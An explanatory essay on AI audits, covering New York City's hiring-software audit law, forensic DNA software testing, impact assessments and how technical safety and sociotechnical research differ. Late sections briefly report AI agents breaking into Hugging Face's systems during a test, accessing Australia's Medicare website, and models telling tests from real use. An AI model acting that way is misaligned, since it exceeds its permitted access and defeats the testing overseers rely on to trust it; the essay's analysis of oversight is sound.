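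According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, the law requires an independent auditor to calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity each year. The employer must publish a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses AI hiring software. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day.

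For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and candidate notices as a job applicant would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit (4.6%) and 13 a notice (3.3%).

These figures don't establish that more than 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool alone, giving its output more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule a human decision. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty.

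The definition also lets employers avoid publishing unfavorable audit results. A company that commissions an audit and gets a low impact ratio could tell its recruiters to give the score slightly less weight, decide that the law no longer applies and publish nothing. If many companies did this, the published audits would make the tools in use look fairer than they are.

### What the published audits leave out

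*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a later and larger search for every audit published under the law. The search took hundreds of hours over 18 months and found 116 audits, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. The city kept no public list, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

About half of the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance*, by contrast, found that 96% of individual ratios in its smaller sample were above 0.8. These results are more compatible than they look, because one audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 15 ratios and each had an independent 4% chance of being low, the chance of at least one low ratio would be:

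1 − 0.96¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

The law doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

A good ratio may be weak evidence about the employer that posts it, because auditors can combine data from several employers and from different jobs. A company can therefore rely on an audit that contains few or none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Pfizer, the bank Citizens and the retailer Burlington all posted audits of tools from HireVue, which sells interview and assessment software. Some of the numbers were identical, and Gerchick and colleagues think they probably came from the same analysis. Combined figures can also hide large gaps within single jobs, as the pymetrics records showed.

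If there is too little real data, an auditor can use test data instead. At least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will be roughly equal for every group, so such an audit can't reveal whether the real tool is biased.

Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If an audit records n applicants from a group, of whom the tool selected s, and a further x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

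s / (n + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose a tool selected half of all white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool selected all 50 instead, the ratio would be about 1.27.

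By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. That figure assumes that the missing applicants all belong to one group, which is unlikely. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures measure how much the audits fail to rule out, not how many tools discriminate.

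Some flaws come from the law itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. The law also doesn't require figures on age or disability, so it would not have produced the evidence Derek Mobley needs for two of his claims against Workday.

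### How the city enforced the law

The city relied mainly on complaints. Mayuga (2025), who then led DCWP, told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency had received few. Mayuga also said the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources when the law passed.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence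 that employers were obeying the law. Rejected applicants also had to know that software had screened them before they could complain, and an employer that ignored the law would not have told them.

DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including problems with auditors' independence and the data.

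Even 17 may understate the problem, because the review took its 32 companies from Cornell University and ACLU lists of employers with published audits. It therefore left out companies that had published nothing, which are the ones most likely to be ignoring the law.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. But it declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints, to research why complaints were so rare, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under this law and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account matches theirs on the main findings.

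Governments can also accept audit recommendations without fully carrying them out. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that New York City had only partly implemented the Comptroller's 2023 recommendations on the city's own use of AI.

The law remains in force, and stricter enforcement now looks more likely. Sam Levine, a former senior federal consumer protection official, took over DCWP in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's guide, notes that the agency has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It names algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine also emphasised enforcing existing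 laws in a speech on regulating AI that autumn. An investigation of an employer that had published no audit would be a good sign of change.

### Passing an audit without meeting its purpose

Better enforcement would not help much if a weak audit could satisfy the rules. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, found this problem in American forensic laboratories, which use software to analyse DNA that may come from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio:

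LR = P(DNA evidence, if the suspect contributed) / P(DNA evidence, if the suspect did not)

A ratio of 1,000 means the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the sample than if it isn't. The result depends partly on human judgement, because an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed DNA to the sample.

A laboratory must run its own tests of how well the software works before using it on real cases. A 2020 standard called ASB 018 sets requirements for these tests, which Jin and colleagues treat as audits. One aim is to find the software's limits. If it became unreliable for mixtures of DNA from five people, for example, the laboratory should not use it on them. Such limits can determine whether a jury sees the evidence. In two federal cases, judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

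Jin and colleagues compared five published audits with the standard's requirements and stated goals. All five could be read as meeting the requirements, but they fell short of the goals at every stage. They mostly tested the software and neglected the people and procedures around it. They avoided describing errors as failures and set no limits on use in response. They also left out details that an outsider would need to check the results.

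Much of the trouble came from the wording of ASB 018. It often requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" something, which they can do with little or no testing, and it leaves important terms undefined.

A weak audit can be worse than none if people trust it. Researchers call it "audit washing" when an audit gives false assurance about an inadequate system. In one federal case about DNA-analysis software, the judge counted the software's compliance with standards in favour of admitting its results. The makers of STRmix, a leading program of this kind, say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 cases worldwide, so many defendants depend on how well such software is tested.

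Five reports are a small sample, and a laboratory may have done more testing than it wrote down. Jin and colleagues did not show that the software gave a wrong answer in any trial. Their evidence is about the standard, which a laboratory could meet without finding out when the software fails.

One company that sells software for screening job applicants announced that an audit under New York City's Local Law 144 had ensured its features were "not influenced by any biases". Gerchick and colleagues found that the published version of the audit didn't state how many applicants from each group it covered.

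### Impact assessments

An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented review of a system's likely or actual effects, made by or for the organisation that builds or uses it. The idea comes largely from environmental law. Since 1970 the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them.

The US National Environmental Policy Act doesn't make an agency choose the least harmful option. In 1989 the Supreme Court said that it prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Its influence came largely from letting residents read a draft assessment, send objections and ask a court to stop the project if the agency had ignored a serious effect. AI assessments have often copied the document without giving the public these powers.

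Canada has one of the most developed schemes. Since 2020, federal departments have had to fill in a questionnaire before they use a new automated system to make or support decisions about people. Each answer earns points for risk, and the total, as a share of the maximum, sets the system's level:

| Level | Score | Outside expert review | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | None | Software may decide |
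| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must decide |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must decide |

The advantage of this scheme is that a higher risk score brings stricter duties, and departments must publish the results. But each department fills in the questionnaire for its own system and has a reason to prefer a low score. A department with enough safeguards can also deduct 15% from its score. A system at 58% would drop to about 49%, which moves it from level III to level II and removes the duty to have a person make the final decision. That may be reasonable if the safeguards work well, but the questionnaire records only what the department says about them.

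The EU's AI Act will require a "fundamental rights impact assessment" for many high-risk uses of AI by public bodies, by private companies that provide public services, and by companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a system, these organisations must describe whom it will affect, how it might harm them, how staff will oversee it and how people can complain. If Thorpe were in the EU, its benefits office would almost certainly have to do one.

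The organisation must send the results to a regulator, and public bodies must also enter a summary in an EU database. But the Act doesn't require organisations to consult the people affected. The duty was meant to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed it to December 2027, along with most other rules for high-risk systems, so nobody can yet measure its effects.

### Do audits protect the companies they examine?

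The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry, argued in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023) that audits risk entrenching the power of technology companies. Audits often reduce a dispute about a system to narrow technical measures, such as an error rate. A company can then improve the measure without anyone asking whether the system should exist. Large companies can also shape the standards and sell auditing tools to others, while people with few resources do much of the work of exposing harm.

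HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit one of its hiring assessments and decided what the audit would cover. Critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results. HireVue stopped using facial analysis, but Birhane and colleagues note that it announced changes only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency.

Defenders of audits reply that even a poor audit can create evidence that other people can use. Local Law 144 is an example. Researchers listed the published audits they found, DCWP used the lists to choose companies for review, and the Comptroller then used the same companies to show how little DCWP had found. All of this depended on employers publishing their audits rather than sending them to the city in confidence.

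Both sides rely mainly on examples. Nobody has compared similar companies with and without required audits to see whether the audited ones gained customers, avoided stricter laws or treated people better. AI Now's warning is most convincing when the company chooses the questions and controls the report, and the reply is most convincing when the results are public.

A "power test" can help to distinguish these cases. It consists of four questions about who controls an audit and who can use it:

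| | *Gender Shades* | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to examine? | The researchers | The law sets the calculation, but employers judge whether it covers their tool |
| Who can see the results? | Anyone | Anyone who finds the summary |
| Who can demand a change? | Nobody | The city can demand an audit or a notice, but not a fairer tool |
| What can affected people do? | Cite the results in a campaign or complaint | Cite the summary, or ask for another selection process, which the employer can refuse |

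The test can help find weak points in a law before it passes. If New York's council had asked who could demand a fairer tool, it might have set a minimum impact ratio or required employers to explain a low one. But the answers don't predict whether a company will fix its system or a regulator will enforce the law. Microsoft cut its software's errors even though nobody could order it to, probably because bad publicity threatened its reputation. New York City rarely used its powers in the law's first two years, although it could fine employers every day.

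## How does this work differ from technical safety research, and which sees what?

An audit under New York City's hiring law shows how a tool treats different groups of applicants. It doesn't test whether the model behind the tool could deceive its users or help someone attack a computer network. Technical safety researchers study questions like these, mostly by testing models, and seldom study hiring.

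| | Technical safety research | Sociotechnical research |
|---|---|---|
| What they examine | A model, alone or with its tools | A system and the organisation that uses it |
| When | Mostly before release | Mostly once people use it |
| Where they look for the source of harm | The model's abilities and aims | Organisations, incentives and how people use the system |
| Main evidence | Tests and experiments on models | Records, interviews, audits and field experiments |

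*Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes two main kinds of safety test. Capability tests measure what a model can do, and propensity tests measure how it tends to behave, for example whether it flatters or deceives people. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) explains that researchers hope to use a model's behaviour in several settings to predict what it will do in others.

Safety researchers often start with a hazard, such as a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry, and work out what harm could follow. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay instead recommends starting with a harm and working back to everything that contributes to it, which may include the model.

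In practice the two kinds of research overlap. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations fits both, and researchers held workshops with families about child-welfare software while an agency was still developing its model.

### A chatbot and people in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people a week.

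Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) developed VERA-MH, a safety test for this situation. It simulates conversations between a chatbot and users who may be suicidal, judges each one and then rates the chatbot. A company can run the test before release, without putting anyone in distress at risk, and can compare two models under the same conditions. Such tests can also show what needs fixing. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that language models handled indirect signs of a crisis poorly, gave formulaic replies and often failed to take account of the user's circumstances.

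A good result says less about the number of people harmed. Suppose a chatbot responds safely in all 1,000 simulated conversations. A chatbot that fails 0.3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all:

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If each of the 1.2 million people had one relevant conversation, that failure rate would mean 3,600 unsafe responses a week. This calculation also assumes that real users behave like simulated ones. According to the Knight Institute's essay, long conversations can make a model's safety training less effective, and some people talk to a chatbot for hours.

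Sociotechnical researchers would interview users and their families and ask what other help was available. They would also want to know why the company chose features that encourage long conversations, who read its reports of users in crisis, and whether those staff could delay a release.

Much of this evidence may come out only in court, where a judge can order a company to hand over internal documents. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that a mother is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints against the company from one week in October, on various grounds, eight of them by state attorneys general. Those eight share lawyers and long identical passages, so a researcher shouldn't count them as independent findings.

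Researchers who follow users over time have trouble telling whether the chatbot caused the outcomes they see. People in distress may seek out chatbots, so heavy users could have worse outcomes than other people even if the chatbot helps them. The company may also replace the model several times during a year-long study. With a simulated test, it can learn within days whether a new model handles the same conversations better than the old one.

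### Disasters that nobody can learn from

Safety researchers' best argument for testing models in advance is that society can't learn from a disaster it doesn't survive. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it threatens roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential.

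Even with a disaster that people could recover from, a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose AI has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that kills ten million people. The chance of ten years without one is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

This risk has an expected toll of 100,000 deaths a year, but an incident database would probably contain nothing about it after a decade. A researcher who counted only harms that had already happened would therefore miss it.

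Tests can give some warning of harm. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Interviews with existing users would very probably not have revealed this risk. A safeguard in the model can also protect people from misuse of every product built on that model. A developer has to add the safeguard before publishing the model's weights, because it can't recall them afterwards.

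Kolt (2024) argues in a law review article on "algorithmic black swans" that AI companies have little incentive to install adequate safeguards because they don't bear the consequences of harms that spread across society. Kolt also argues that regulators who concentrate on immediate risks leave this problem unsolved.

Nobody knows the probability of the accident. If it were 0.01% a year, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths instead of 100,000, and ten years without an accident wouldn't show which estimate was right. Capability tests don't provide the probability either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises current benchmarks for failing to estimate how likely real-world hazards are.

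Some critics go further and say that attention to unlikely disasters takes money and talent away from helping people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the "distraction argument". It is convincing only if the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint from the other side, the "scoping argument", that engineers can't easily turn calls for justice or inclusivity into changes to a model.

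### What a good test score leaves out

Some of the best evidence for the sociotechnical side comes from the safety report by Bengio and colleagues. In one study it describes, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another study, models that did well on medical benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

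People use a product rather than a bare model. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that access to web search changed models' answers, and recommends testing the interfaces that the public uses. Staff are also part of the system. Chen and Metcalf describe Sepsis Watch, a programme at Duke University Hospital that uses machine learning to detect sepsis. Its designers had focused on doctors' expertise, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of interpreting the warnings and fitting them into patients' care. An accuracy test would not have shown how much the programme depended on them.

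The Knight Institute's essay compares this problem to Hurricane Katrina. After the levees failed in New Orleans, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But the nearly 1,400 deaths also resulted from run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure, which better levees don't repair. Similarly, a developer could improve a chatbot's replies to suicidal users while local crisis services stayed closed at night.

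Model tests also don't cover the developer's own choices. To get labelled examples for making GPT-3's language less toxic, OpenAI hired an outsourcing firm in Kenya whose workers read descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. As Chen and Metcalf point out, OpenAI protected its users by exposing poorly paid workers to the same material. A test of the model would have shown only that its language had become less toxic.

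The Knight Institute's essay argues that developers can't avoid responsibility by blaming users for ignoring the rules. It gives the example of car manufacturers, who have to plan for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even if a contract forbids it. By that standard, a company that knows people use its chatbot as a therapist would still be responsible for that use even if its terms of service banned it.

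These examples show that a good score doesn't guarantee safety, but testing can still reveal problems. A chatbot that fails half of its simulated crisis conversations is probably unsafe for real users too. Researchers also can't study every setting in which hundreds of millions of people use a product. The essay itself accepts that changing a model's training data may greatly reduce some harms.

### What the agent incidents of 2026 added

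Both sides could find support in the break-in at Hugging Face and the access to Australia's Medicare website. Safety researchers had long warned that AI agents might exploit loopholes in their tests, get round controls and act together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that almost only safety papers raised concerns about collusion between agents. They also cite a 2022 ethics paper arguing that worries about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. That objection is much weaker now that agents have broken into another company's systems. The incidents are very far from a global catastrophe, and they don't show how likely one is.

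The incidents were also failures of oversight. Knowing more about the models' abilities would not by itself have made OpenAI tell Australia about the Medicare access sooner.

The Hugging Face case also makes testing harder to separate from use, because the agents harmed an outside company while taking part in a safety-related test. A developer that tests models before release therefore also needs someone to supervise the tests, and sociotechnical researchers have reason to study AI laboratories as workplaces where systems are already in use.

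### Who writes papers with whom?

Two studies have tried to measure how far apart the fields are. Both compare safety with "AI ethics", which includes sociotechnical research as well as philosophy and mathematical work on fairness.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 computing conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained any of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. A paper counted as purely safety or purely ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed if they came from both. They labeled authors the same way, based on all their papers.

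The main result is that 83.1% of links between co-authors joined two people on the same side. The figure was 73.5% for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for links involving an ethics researcher. The overall figure is higher than both because a link across the divide lowers each side's percentage but appears only once in the total. These invented counts give almost exactly the published percentages:

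| Co-authors | Links |
|---|---|
| Safety and safety | 100 |
| Ethics and ethics | 77 |
| Safety and ethics | 36 |

Safety: 100 / (100 + 36) ≈ 73.5%

Ethics: 77 / (77 + 36) ≈ 68.1%

Overall: (100 + 77) / 213 ≈ 83.1%

If these authors had chosen partners at random, about 51% of links would have stayed within one side, so 83.1% is well above chance. But the close fit suggests that the calculation used only two groups, although 51% of the authors in the network were mixed. If so, it must have either left those authors out or assigned each of them to a side. Either way, the 83.1% figure doesn't show mixed authors separately, and they include many of the people most likely to connect the fields.

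Co-authors also tend to get the same label automatically, because a safety paper's keywords count towards the label of everyone who wrote it. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with results from randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling doesn't remove this effect. A better test would label each pair using only the papers they wrote separately.

The choice of keywords also matters. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, although researchers in both fields study both. In a check of 225 papers, the safety keywords wrongly matched 41% of the papers they should have rejected, and the ethics keywords wrongly matched 56%. The language model removed many of these errors, and two people each agreed with more than 90% of its decisions in a sample of 120. The paper reports these agreement figures as Cohen's kappa, but they match the plain rate of agreement.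 Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the true values would be lower.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two sides. With shuffled labels the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration has little to do with the divide. The few people who write with a great many others will connect almost any two groups.

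The distance between safety and ethics researchers is also less striking than the headline suggests. A chain of up to five co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each group, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

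### Do papers discuss the other field?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of papers rather than their authorship. Their ethics collection contains all 1,775 papers from two conferences since 2018. Safety research has no equivalent peer-reviewed conference, so they gathered 1,780 papers from an existing dataset and the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

GPT-6 Luna, a language model, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. One was for engagement, or how seriously the paper discusses the other field. The other was for integration, or how far it combines the concerns of both. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. The table covers the 3,536 papers whose full text was available:

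| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Coexistence: 72 |
| High engagement | Confrontation: 32 | Bridging: 59 |

Disengagement therefore accounts for 95.4% of papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores show only that direct discussion is rare, not whether researchers avoid it on purpose. A paper about making a robot's vision more reliable would count as disengaged simply because it didn't discuss ethics. Specialised papers in most sciences probably say little about neighbouring fields, and the study doesn't compare this pair of fields with any other.

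The study probably undercounts bridging papers because of how it selected its sample. It excludes work that describes itself as "sociotechnical AI safety", which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call a natural candidate for bridging. It also uses two conferences to represent ethics, which leaves out research in law, medicine and sociology journals.

To check the language model, the researchers scored 272 papers themselves. Their initial agreement with it, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations for the scores they disagreed with and changed some of their own, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. Because those explanations had influenced the researchers, the higher figures are not independent support for the model.

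Only 100 of those 272 papers came from a random sample of the disengaged group. Suppose the model had overlooked bridging in 2% of that whole group. There would be about 67 more bridging papers, more than doubling the total, and a random sample of 100 would have a 13% chance of containing none of them:

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

Disengagement would still be above 93%, so errors of this size hardly affect the main result. They matter more for comparisons between the small groups, such as the 1.5% of ethics papers that confronted safety research and the 0.3% of safety papers that confronted ethics.

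About 31% of the 59 bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, such as whose values a model should follow, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None dealt with making models robust to attack, which 20% of disengaged papers covered. Researchers in the two fields seem to engage with each other more often on what AI should do than on how to make it work.

The divide is probably real, since the two studies both find it and have different weaknesses. Official reports are harder to classify. Roytburg and Miller say that landmark international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, citing the first *International AI Safety Report*. But Bengio and colleagues note that the 2025 edition did cover bias, privacy, environmental effects and copyright. They dropped these subjects in 2026 to focus on risks from the most advanced models and to complement other assessments, including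 one by the United Nations. Shalaleh Rismani and Rishi Bommasani, whose work on sociotechnical harms and hiring software belongs to the other tradition, also helped write the 2026 edition.

### Concentration of power

Some safety researchers now worry about a danger that no test of a single model could reveal. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe a scenario in which one actor or a small group gains power through AI, uses it to severely disempower most people, and then makes its position permanent, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

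Their figures mostly concern the first step. In early 2026 Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures don't show that the companies have disempowered anyone.

Grey and Segerie also count power concentration as a systemic risk that can arise without any AI system behaving badly. This is close to the sociotechnical view that harm comes from organisations and incentives. But sociotechnical researchers usually study power that people already experience, such as an employer's control over content moderators, while Stead and Hobbs are concerned with a possible future in which control becomes irreversible.

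Fieldwork could help connect the two. Stead and Hobbs point out that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and that AI could make those people unnecessary. The Australian compliance officer who warned that Robodebt's debts were wrong did not stop the scheme, but her testimony later helped a royal commission establish what senior officials had known. If AI agents had done her job, there might have been no such witness. Researchers could count how many harmful orders in an organisation would still need the cooperation of someone who could refuse, and track how that number changes as the organisation automates.

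The two sides may still want different remedies. Letting only a few vetted companies build the most powerful models could make misuse easier to prevent, but it would also give those companies more power. Publishing model weights spreads power more widely but makes safeguards easier to remove. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say researchers from both fields should work on this conflict together.

### Transparency and behaviour under test

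Both sides also want companies to disclose more about their training data. Safety researchers have found that removing certain material can prevent a model from learning dangerous biology, but Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely check what a company's training data contains. Sociotechnical researchers want similar disclosures to find out whose work or personal information a company used.

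However, the two groups often need different explanations of a model's decisions. A safety researcher may want to trace a decision through the calculations inside the model. Even a complete trace could be useless to an honest claimant in Thorpe, who needs to know which fact raised the fraud score and what document would correct it.

Misleading tests are a problem for both fields. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Detecting this requires evidence from ordinary use to compare with the test results. Asking the developer may not be enough, because a model may have picked up the behaviour in training without the developer's knowledge.

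*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a kind of test that draws on both traditions and measures "harmful capability uplift", or how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. Suppose researchers give 200 volunteers a harmless task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one, and randomly choose half of them to use a chatbot. If 15 of the 100 with the chatbot succeed, compared with 6 of the 100 without it, the estimated uplift is nine percentage points.

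This trial can give a very different answer from a test of the model alone. A model that can answer many questions about dangerous chemistry may give people little extra help if they can find the same facts in a library, while a model that can answer fewer may help more by correcting a beginner's mistakes. But with 100 people in each group, the 95% range for the uplift runs from about zero to 18 points, and paid volunteers may give up much sooner than a determined attacker would.
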